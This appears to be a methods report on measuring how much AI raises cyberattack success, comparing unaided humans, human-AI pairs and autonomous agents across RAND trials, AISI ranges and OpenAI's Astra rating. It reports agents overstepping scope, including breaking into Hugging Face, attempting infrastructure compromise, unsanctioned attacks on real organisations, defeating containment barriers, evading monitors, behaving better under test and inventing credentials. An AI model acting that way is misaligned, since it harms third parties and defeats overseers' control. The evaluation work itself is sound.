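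Recent contest results have the same problem on a larger scale. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes challenges that used to take a long time and are now solved quickly, and gives AI assistance as the most plausible main cause. In 2026, some entrants used AI agents to compete, and the organisers' logs recorded automated scanning and wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them. An evaluator who took H from that year's scoreboard would set it too high and so underestimate uplift. To prevent or detect AI use in the control group, evaluators can log what participants do, block AI services, and ask participants afterwards whether they used any.

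### Fixed and moving baselines

The last two rows of the table involve a dispute about principle as well as procedure. OpenAI sets a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats but none for cyber, so anyone judging its cyber thresholds has to choose between a fixed baseline and one that moves as new models come out.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in saying which baseline they used.

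The case for a moving baseline is that it reflects what a developer can prevent by withholding a model. Suppose novices already succeed 35% of the time with an open-weight model, and a new model would raise that to 50%. Nobody can recall the open-weight model, so withholding the new one prevents at most the extra 15 percentage points. If the new model only matched the old one, withholding it would prevent almost nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

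*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that cyberattacks, unlike rogue AI, were a problem before AI, so a threshold should usually concern the harm that AI adds. It says this harm should be counted in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) criticises moving baselines but accepts that a difference is generally easier to measure than a model's total risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

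A fixed baseline also becomes less useful in practice as models improve. Once nearly all of them offer substantial uplift over the tools of 2021, the threshold can no longer distinguish a release that changes little from one that changes a great deal.

With a moving baseline, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release reaching the threshold. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises a novice's success rate by 10 points over the best one before it. The rate climbs from 5% to 55%. If the threshold is an uplift of 20 points over the best available model, none of the five releases reaches it. If uplift is measured from the original 5% instead, the second release reaches the threshold, and the fifth is 50 points above the baseline.

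Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which every model looks safe on its own while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of the cyber thresholds and worry that developers will come to treat growing capability as acceptable progress. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, earlier work from the same group, accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can help assess a single release, but calls it bad policy for developers of open-weight models to judge each release against the last.

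Jackson and colleagues probably overstate how many frameworks assess new models against the current state of the art. They write that most do, but Williams and colleagues found references to competitors' models in at least six of thirteen frameworks, and some of those references were only implicit. Amazon's reference to "existing tools", for example, may or may not include AI models. This ambiguity is itself a problem, because a developer can choose the interpretation after seeing the results.

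Other industries also compare new systems with the state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But it says mature safety-critical industries mostly judge systems against a stable baseline, while AI developers use various baselines that keep shifting. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

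#### When a rival's model is already available

A rival's release of an unprotected model does not make a developer's safeguards useless, even if the two models are equally capable. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt to break into a company network. The rival's model gives them a 50% success rate, while the developer's model, with safeguards, gives them only 10%. If 600 of them use the rival's model and 400 use the developer's, they break into 340 networks. If the developer removes its safeguards because the rival has none, all 1,000 have a 50% chance and they break into 500. Without safeguards, the developer's model offers no uplift over the rival's, but removing them still leads to 160 more intrusions.

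The example works because 400 attackers did not switch. Williams and colleagues list three conditions needed for misuse risk to stay the same: attackers know about the riskier model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. They also doubt that a developer can measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately enough to know whether it is in this position. They say the argument for matching a rival is even weaker for loss of control, because two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster could together carry about a 2% chance.

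The same reasoning applies when a developer builds rivals' models into the baseline from the start. Under its framework, Microsoft considers the uplift a model provides over currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for making Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers also count the models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

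The critics have the better case when evaluators are judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a threshold should mark the same level of danger from year to year and a moving baseline cannot do that. The supporters are right that a developer cannot learn from a fixed baseline what withholding a model would achieve. Evaluators can measure uplift against both baselines in the same trial by adding a group that has an open-weight model but not the system under test. If a cyber threshold does not specify a baseline, the sensible default for the rating is a group of people with current conventional tools and no AI. The comparison with the open-weight model then helps in deciding how to respond to the rating.

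That second comparison should include only models an attacker can obtain, in the form available to him. It should include a rival's closed model with its safeguards on, and the rival may withdraw the model or tighten those safeguards at any time. Because a competent user can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards by further training, the comparison should include such a model without them.

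A baseline without AI will become harder to estimate over time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk in a world without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then works out how much AI adds. But the most recent years of that history already include attackers who used AI. According to the paper, loss of control has no such baseline.

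### What people in the AI condition may do

Real attackers will use a model in whatever way works best for them. If evaluators give their participants a chatbot when attackers can use an agent, T and misuse uplift will both be too low. RAND's two studies of the same set of challenges show how much this choice may matter.

Aguirre and colleagues ran the first study, the trial of 157 people, between September 2025 and January 2026. They recruited novices and more technical participants, all below the level of expert offensive researchers, and set them three attack chains covering network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges.

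The estimated gains on the easiest chain, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, are uncertain because the groups were small. If half of the 157 participants were novices, for example, each condition would have had about 39 of them. If their completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even more uncertain.

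The trial had two other results that a success rate alone would not show. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who did were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. These speeds are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helps some slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, they raise the average time with AI, and the comparison understates how much time AI saves.

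Safeguards also affected T. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people, about one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models as released, with safeguards in place. This is appropriate for judging the risk from a released product, but a capability threshold usually concerns what the model could do without safeguards. A patient attacker may also get round them. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when someone broke a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, even though the same models identified the safety concern when asked about it separately.

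#### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues published the second study in June 2026. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, needed less than an hour for each challenge and almost no human help. The whole set cost less than $20 in model usage fees.

An evaluator with only the first study would put T minus H for the harder chains close to zero, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. Adding the second study would make the estimate much higher, because anyone who could install Claude Code and pay $20 apparently had a way to complete them. The higher estimate is the better guide to what attackers could do by mid-2026, but the two studies do not show that switching from a chatbot to an agent caused the improvement.

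Several things changed between the two studies. The models were newer, and Claude Code could run commands and read the results by itself. The newer models may also have refused less often, either because the safeguards were different or because the prompts were less likely to provoke a refusal. And researchers, rather than recruited novices, typed the prompts. To separate the effect of the newer models from that of the agent interface, evaluators would need to test an older model and a newer one, each both as a chatbot and as an agent, with safeguards off in every test. If the older model did nearly as well as the newer one when it ran as an agent, most of the improvement would come from the interface.

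Neither study's targets had active defenders. A company's security team might notice an intruder and lock him out, and this might hinder a fast, noisy agent more than a careful person. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need people who can detect and counter an attack, and that tests of offence alone leave out the help AI gives to defenders. The studies are therefore evidence about poorly defended systems with known kinds of weakness, and much weaker evidence about a well-defended bank.

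One model in the follow-up also used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a warning about systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack. It is also a measurement problem, because an agent that starts from someone else's half-finished intrusion has an easier task. Evaluators should restore the target to its original state before every run, and they need several runs to report a success rate instead of just "solved".

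#### The strongest realistic use

Attackers were already handing large parts of their work to AI before RAND's follow-up. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for ways in, broke into networks, stole passwords and wrote the ransom notes. A trial in which participants could only ask the AI questions would not have measured the risk this criminal posed.

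The AI condition therefore needs to include an agent, and participants need permission to give it the entire task. They may also need to know that an agent can handle a whole task. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompting often held players back, and someone who has used only chatbots may break a job into small questions out of habit. A short guide to installing and starting the agent would be fair, since an attacker could find one online, but telling participants which weakness to attack would be unfair unless the threshold concerns attackers who already know it.

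The computing budget should match the attacker's as well. According to a 2026 report in The Decoder, a technology news site, Lyptus Research tested how long a hacking task models can complete half of the time, measuring length by the time human experts need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. If evaluators stop the agent at two million tokens when the attackers they worry about could easily afford ten million, they will miss much of the uplift.

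T should be the result from the most effective method the attacker could realistically use. Suppose novices in a trial succeed 15% of the time by working with a chatbot, while the agent succeeds 40% of the time when given the goal and no further help. H is 5%. The uplift based on the trial's figures is 10 points, but a novice who can start the agent gains at least 35. Averaging the two results would be accurate only for an attacker who keeps using the worse method half the time.

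### When a novice only starts the agent

A novice who installs an agent, types in "read the protected file on the database server" and does nothing more is using AI to commit a crime, so his attack belongs in the human-and-agent condition. But the agent has also worked without help after receiving its goal, which is the definition of the agent-alone condition. If the agent succeeds in 40% of such runs, T for this way of using it and A are both 40%.

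Evaluators can use those runs for two judgments. For a misuse threshold, they subtract H, which is 5% for novices, from the 40% and get 35 points. For an autonomous-operation threshold, they usually compare the 40% directly with the level the threshold sets, without subtracting H.

The novice's skill hardly affects these runs, since he contributes nothing after setting the goal. An expert who also only set the goal would succeed 40% of the time too. Uplift still differs between attackers, but only because H, their success rate without the AI, differs. On the original network, a technically trained person who succeeds 30% of the time alone would gain 10 points by handing over the task. An expert who succeeds 80% of the time alone would lose 40 points, so he would presumably work in some other way.

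A misuse judgment, unlike an autonomy judgment, also depends on whether a real novice could start the agent. The novice would have to install it, pay for it and write a request that the model does not refuse. In RAND's follow-up, the researchers did all this themselves. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, although chatbots can now help them. Evaluators could check this cheaply by giving twenty novices a computer, a payment card and a goal, and counting how many get an agent running.

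Whether a novice could have installed the agent doesn't matter for autonomy, but any human intervention after installation does. If a researcher restarted a hung process, evaluators can keep that run in the misuse analysis, because a novice could probably have done the same, and exclude it from the autonomy analysis. They can do this only if they recorded when the researcher intervened and how.

The two findings do not independently confirm each other. If the agent did well because the target was unusually easy, or because a solution was in its training data, both judgments will be wrong in the same direction.

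## Choosing the comparison for an autonomous-operation judgment

For an autonomous-operation threshold, evaluators first measure A and compare it with the required level. The operator's contribution, T minus A, comes second because it can help explain a result but can't distinguish a strong agent from a weak one. The three agents below are invented.

| Agent | A | T | T minus A | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
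| Strong | 90% | 92% | 2 points | The attack usually succeeds, with or without a person |
| Weak | 1% | 3% | 2 points | The attack nearly always fails, with or without a person |
| Dependent | 20% | 80% | 60 points | A person supplies something that most of the successes need |

The strong and weak agents have the same T minus A, although the strong one breaks in 90 times as often when working alone. Dividing T by A is even worse. The ratio is 3 for the weak agent and about 1.02 for the strong one, so the weak agent seems to benefit more from its operator, although the two together still fail 97% of the time.

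Small differences also take many attempts to measure. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, evaluators would need about 3,200 attempts in each condition to distinguish 90% from 92%, and half of the total would need human participants. But 12 successes in 12 independent runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that A is above 70%. Evaluators can therefore often tell whether A passes an absolute threshold from a few agent runs, without recruiting anyone.

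T minus A also has an upper limit, because T cannot exceed 100%. If A is 90%, an operator can add at most 10 percentage points, however skilled. An easy test therefore makes operators look unnecessary. Evaluators who want to measure what operators contribute need a task that the agent often fails.

The dependent agent's 60 points show that a person still matters, but the agent could still be dangerous on its own. If it can make ten independent attempts on the same network, it gets in at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders and several may fail for the same reason. Still, a success-rate threshold means little unless evaluators state how many attempts it allows.

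### What counts as unsupervised

Even in an agent-alone run, people pick the target, set the goal and build the software around the model. They may also restart a stalled process, as the researchers did in RAND's follow-up, or approve risky steps. Developers don't specify in their thresholds which of these actions "without human intervention" allows, so evaluators have to write a rule before the first run.

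One workable rule is to count a human action as help unless someone who knew nothing about the target's weaknesses could have written a simple script in advance to do it. The table applies this rule to common cases.

| What the person does | Treatment in an agent-alone run |
|---|---|
| Picks the target | Allowed if he names an organisation or system, but not if he points to a weakness in it |
| Sets the goal | Allowed once, before the run, with the exact wording on record |
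| Builds the tooling | Allowed if the tools are general and ready before the run; a tool made for this target is help |
| Restarts a stalled process | Allowed if a script does it in the same way in every run; a manual restart is an intervention |
| Approves steps | Help if he can refuse or redirect; otherwise a script can approve everything |
| Watches for safety | Allowed if he can only stop the run; evaluators report every run he stops |

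A human who only approves or rejects an agent's choices can still supply most of the skill. Suppose an attack has five decision points, each with two plausible options, one of which ruins the attack. An agent that guesses will succeed about 3% of the time. If an expert vetoes each bad choice, the agent will succeed every time, even though the expert types only "yes" or "no". Counting the expert's messages or words would greatly understate his contribution.

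An agent's autonomous success rate can depend on whether restarting a process counts as human help. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 20 runs untouched and in another 4 after a researcher restarts a process, its rate is 40% if restarts count as help and 60% if they don't. Only the second figure meets a 50% threshold. The best remedy is to automate the restarts and run the test again. If that isn't possible, evaluators can report both figures and base the judgment on the rule they wrote before the test.

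### GTG-1002 and "mostly autonomous" attacks

A campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows why evaluators need such a rule. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

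Those decisions were important. People chose the targets and built the framework the agents worked in. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. Under the rule above, a run can still count as agent-alone if people choose the targets and build a general framework beforehand, but the approvals rule that out here because the operators could have refused.

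The "80 to 90%" figure measures the share of the work the AI did, not how often the attack would have succeeded without people. If an attack takes 1,000 actions and a person performs five, the agent has done 99.5% of the actions, but without that person the attack might still stop at the first of those five. Counting hours or decisions instead of actions would also change the percentage.

People were probably needed at least to check results. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that didn't work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators' approvals may still have added nothing, since spies have reasons to keep control of an operation even when their tools work well, as a clumsy intrusion could expose them. The campaign is evidence about T in the hands of a well-resourced group. To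 estimate A, someone would have to give the same agents the same kind of goal and withhold the approvals.

### AISI's agent-alone tests

AISI has done roughly this on its cyber ranges, where models act autonomously. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate range. The model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI estimated that people would need around 20 hours for the whole attack. That estimate gives the task's length but can't be used as H, because it doesn't show how many people would succeed.

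The 6 successes in 10 attempts that AISI reported in May came from a newer version of the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the recorded values of A are probably too low. The average of 22 completed steps suggests that many failed runs got far. A person who could supply the missing step might have turned several of them into successes, which would make T minus A large.

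The network was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI planted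 no route to the goal, which was to recover the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password that attackers can reuse) of the research domain's main administrator account. The models started on a machine with hacking tools but no login credentials.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming independent runs.

| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval for A |
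|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer, even with so few runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the model's interval to about 62%, which would rarely change a judgment.

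GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is the better guide to what an attacker should expect. Neither median cost would deter a criminal, but the time could matter in a defended network, where a security team would have nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra.

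#### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

These runs fit the rule for unsupervised operation well. The agents received only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test. Such monitoring doesn't help an agent find a way into the target.

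The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. The range had no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, including one that guards stored credentials. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, as AISI had intended them to do. The result is therefore evidence about an attacker who is already partly inside, and AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately.

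CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability on this range, since better software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results. But A could be lower on a real network, because the missing security team and the router error probably made success easier. Evaluators can't offset these effects against the possible improvements, because nobody has measured the size of either.

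The missing defenders may be the most serious gap. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of hacking challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in most areas but almost none in evasion, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Evasion is also the skill that Zero Energy tested least. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise says that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

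AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and an absolute autonomy threshold doesn't require that measurement. Zero Energy would also be a poor place to measure how much an operator adds to the success rate, because A at or near 100% leaves little room for improvement. A skilled operator could still save time or money.

### What OpenAI relied on for Astra's Critical rating

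OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. A model meets the Critical level if it can either develop zero-day exploits without human intervention or carry out whole attacks from a high-level goal. OpenAI didn't say which condition Astra had met, but its description of the rating and most of its evidence concern the first.

Some of that evidence came from automated benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why this result is weaker than it looks. Astra may have seen the flaws during training, and in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and exploited another it remembered instead. The benchmark also gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent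 that succeeds in 40% of its attempts would succeed at least once in five about 92% of the time, so the score isn't a single-attempt success rate. The agent also gets a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, whereas it would have to discover a zero-day itself.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it found and used two zero-days during the tests. This is more relevant to the threshold, but the benchmark's main task still begins with a known flaw.

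Two tests led by OpenAI's experts match the first condition best. One targeted a browser and the other targeted the core of an operating system. In each, Astra had to find unknown flaws and turn them into a working attack. It received a goal, the target's source code, ready-to-run copies of the target and standard research tools, and it could use the web and up to 64 subagents.

OpenAI designed these exercises to test Astra's work without human direction. In ordinary research of this kind, a person points the agent towards a promising part of the software, adds ideas and stops it from following dead ends. In these exercises, the experts could supervise only to ensure safety and validate results. They could not give Astra expert knowledge or influence the direction of its research.

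Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. In the browser test, it had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

Nobody steered the research, but people chose the targets, set the goals, prepared the environment and checked the results. In the browser test they also gave a second instruction after seeing the first result. A strict evaluator would count that as an intervention, because it took expert judgment to notice that the first success wasn't good enough. The intervention was small, because the experts told Astra which version to attack but not how to attack it. OpenAI could have avoided the question by specifying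 the official release at the start. The operating-system test doesn't have this problem.

A bigger limitation is that OpenAI reports these as individual successes without saying how many attempts Astra made, so they show that Astra can do such work but not how often it succeeds. There are also only two targets, not "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating depends partly on the zero-days Astra found elsewhere.

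Irregular's tests provide evidence on both sides. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The solved challenges included zero-days in a widely used database system and in mobile software. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular says the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". For one of the successful browser attacks, the evaluators had switched off the sandbox that normally confines a compromised page.

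OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI may have drawn out more of the model's ability. Astra had web access in OpenAI's expert-led tests but no public internet access in Irregular's environments. A failure in Irregular's tests is weaker evidence than a success in OpenAI's, if OpenAI's targets were as well protected as it says. On balance the rating seems justified, though the threshold would be easier to check if OpenAI defined "many" and "hardened".

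The September evidence for the second condition was thinner. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, with an average success rate of 59%, but these were constructed scenarios. Zero Energy is closer to what the condition describes, because the agents were given only an objective and had to devise their own route through a protected network. According to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers said the findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. An evaluator who thinks a hardened target must include people monitoring it could still disagree.

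None of the evidence depended on T minus A. Astra built the exploits without OpenAI's experts steering it, so it would have met the first condition even if OpenAI had found that their steering could have halved its time.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In all these tests, someone told an agent to attack, which would be misuse if that person were a criminal. OpenAI treats unauthorised attacks by the agent itself as a separate pathway that needs different safeguards.

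To tell misuse from autonomous operation, evaluators need to compare each action with the scope that the user or developer authorised. Knowing that a person typed a goal isn't enough. If an attack falls outside that scope, nobody asked for it and nobody's chance of success has gone up, so T minus H can't measure the risk. Evaluators can still use A to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed if it tries, but they also need to consider how often it tries and how well other systems contain it.

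As a first approximation, the expected number of incidents is the number of tasks multiplied by the rate at which the agent attempts an unauthorised attack, the chance that an attempt would succeed, and the chance that containment fails to stop it. If an agent performs a million tasks and attempts an attack in one of every 10,000, with a 90% chance that each attempt would succeed and a 5% chance that containment fails, the expected number is 4.5. If the agent never attempts an attack, the expected number is zero, even if an attempt would succeed 90% of the time.

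The factors are not independent, because an agent that is good at hacking may also be good at escaping containment. OpenAI tested this with software resembling some of the inner barriers in its own systems. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because further barriers surround them, but a rise in A may still weaken containment. If the chance of escape in the invented example rose from 5% to 20%, the expected number of incidents would rise from 4.5 to 18, even if the agent tried no more often. Monitoring may weaken too, since Astra sometimes succeeded in certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors.

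Evidence about how often agents attempt attacks is harder to interpret than evidence about A. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI built tests that gave a model a very hard task and the opportunity to try to compromise the surrounding infrastructure instead. In the tests that simulated the evaluation's environment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victims rely on) more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models.

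Both findings can be true, because the tendency to overstep depends on the situation as well as the model, and each finding covers only the kind of temptation its test offered. Even if a model made no attempt to overstep in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 attempts in a million similar tasks. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its own alignment results.

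In 2026, AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. The incident is much better evidence of a real tendency to overstep than a high value of A would be, because the agents acted outside the limits they had been given. But it doesn't show how often agents overstep in general, because these agents were already doing offensive work, which most users never request, and the result depends on the model and the evaluation's setup. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted this way.

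The incident also affects how evaluators can measure A. They need to run capable agents with safeguards off and nobody intervening, which is dangerous if an agent leaves the test environment. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection and described changes to its evaluation security in October. An evaluator who can't provide comparable isolation should postpone the agent-alone runs, even if that leaves the autonomy judgment without its most important figure.

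## What can be inferred when a test condition is missing

Evaluators who can't run an agent safely may still have H and T from a trial with people. Many tests have the opposite gap. On Zero Energy, for example, AISI ran the models alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. In either case, evaluators can put limits on the missing figure because an operator can always do nothing.

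### What the measured conditions guarantee

Suppose an attacker may start the agent and leave it alone. If he always picks the best method open to him, he succeeds at least as often as the agent does by itself, so T is at least A. He may also ignore the AI system and work as he did before, so T is at least H. Since T can't exceed 100%, subtracting H gives a range for misuse uplift:

A − H ≤ T − H ≤ 100% − H

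A minus H is therefore a lower bound on misuse uplift. If the agent does worse than the unaided person, the lower bound is zero.

The same assumption applies when evaluators have tested people with the agent but not the agent alone. It implies that A is no higher than T, so if the pair usually fails, the agent alone must usually fail too. The table gives the inferences for each result, where "often" and "usually" refer to success rates over many attempts.

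| Result | Misuse threshold | Autonomous-operation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone often succeeds | Supports the concern, because uplift is at least A minus H | Supports the concern, because A is the figure the threshold needs |
| The agent alone usually fails | Does not clear the model, because T could be anywhere up to 100% | Counts against the concern, if the agent had good tools and enough budget |
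| The pair often succeeds | Supports the concern if H is much lower | Does not establish autonomy, because A could be anywhere from zero to T |
| The pair usually fails | Counts against the concern, because uplift can't exceed T | Counts against the concern, because A can't exceed T |

With only H and A, evaluators can show that a model crosses a misuse threshold, but not that it stays below one. In the invented intrusion trial, A was 40% and H was 5%, so uplift is at least 35 points. If the threshold is 20 points, evaluators don't need to test people using the agent to conclude that the model crosses it.

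Now suppose that H is still 5% but A is only 10%. The guaranteed uplift is 5 points, but the actual uplift could be anywhere from 5 to 95 points. For example, the agent might find a working password in most runs but fail to notice that it also opens the database server. A person who spots this could make most of the failed runs succeed by typing one sentence. T could then be 60%, which would make the uplift 55 points. An evaluator who looked only at the guaranteed uplift might wrongly report that the model falls well short of the 20-point threshold.

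Small samples weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and 2 of 40 unaided people succeed on the same task. The observed gap is 55 points. But the 95% interval for the agent's success rate starts at about 26%, and the interval for unaided people ends at about 17%, so a cautious evaluator would count on only 9 points. Taking the worst end of both intervals is stricter than necessary, but it shows that a large observed gap may not be enough to establish that a 20-point threshold has been met. Running the agent more times is usually the cheapest way to reduce the uncertainty.

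### When the inferences fail

The bounds assume that people leave the agent alone whenever that works best, but people often don't. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, for example, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Suppose the agent alone succeeds 40% of the time (A = 40%), but participants keep interrupting it and succeed only 25% of the time. An evaluator who had only the human trial would conclude that A is at most 25%, and so wrongly judge the agent to be below a 35% threshold for autonomous operation. The misuse bound is more reliable in this case. Participants gained 20 points instead of the guaranteed 35, but an attacker who learned to stop interrupting would gain the full 35. The bound describes the best method realistically available to an attacker, which is what a misuse judgment usually concerns.

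Some attackers may be unable to start the agent. If 70% of novices can get it running and the rest still succeed 5% of the time, T for the whole group is at least 29.5% (70% of 40%, plus 30% of 5%). The guaranteed uplift falls from 35 points to 24.5. This assumes the agent does equally well whoever starts it.

The bounds also fail if the conditions differ in anything besides the people. In RAND's trial, most pairs of participants failed the harder attack chains, which newer models running as agents later solved. The participants had chatbots that could not do the work unattended, so their failure does not set an upper bound on what an agent could do.

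A difference in computing budget can have a similar effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AISI's range The Last Ones in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If the agent working alone has 100 million tokens and participants' accounts are capped at 10 million, T could easily be lower than A.

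Safeguards may also differ between the two tests. Evaluators often switch them off for agent-alone runs, while participants in a human trial may use the released product and meet refusals. A minus H is then a lower bound on uplift for an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards. That suits most capability thresholds, but it overstates the minimum uplift an ordinary user would get from the released product.

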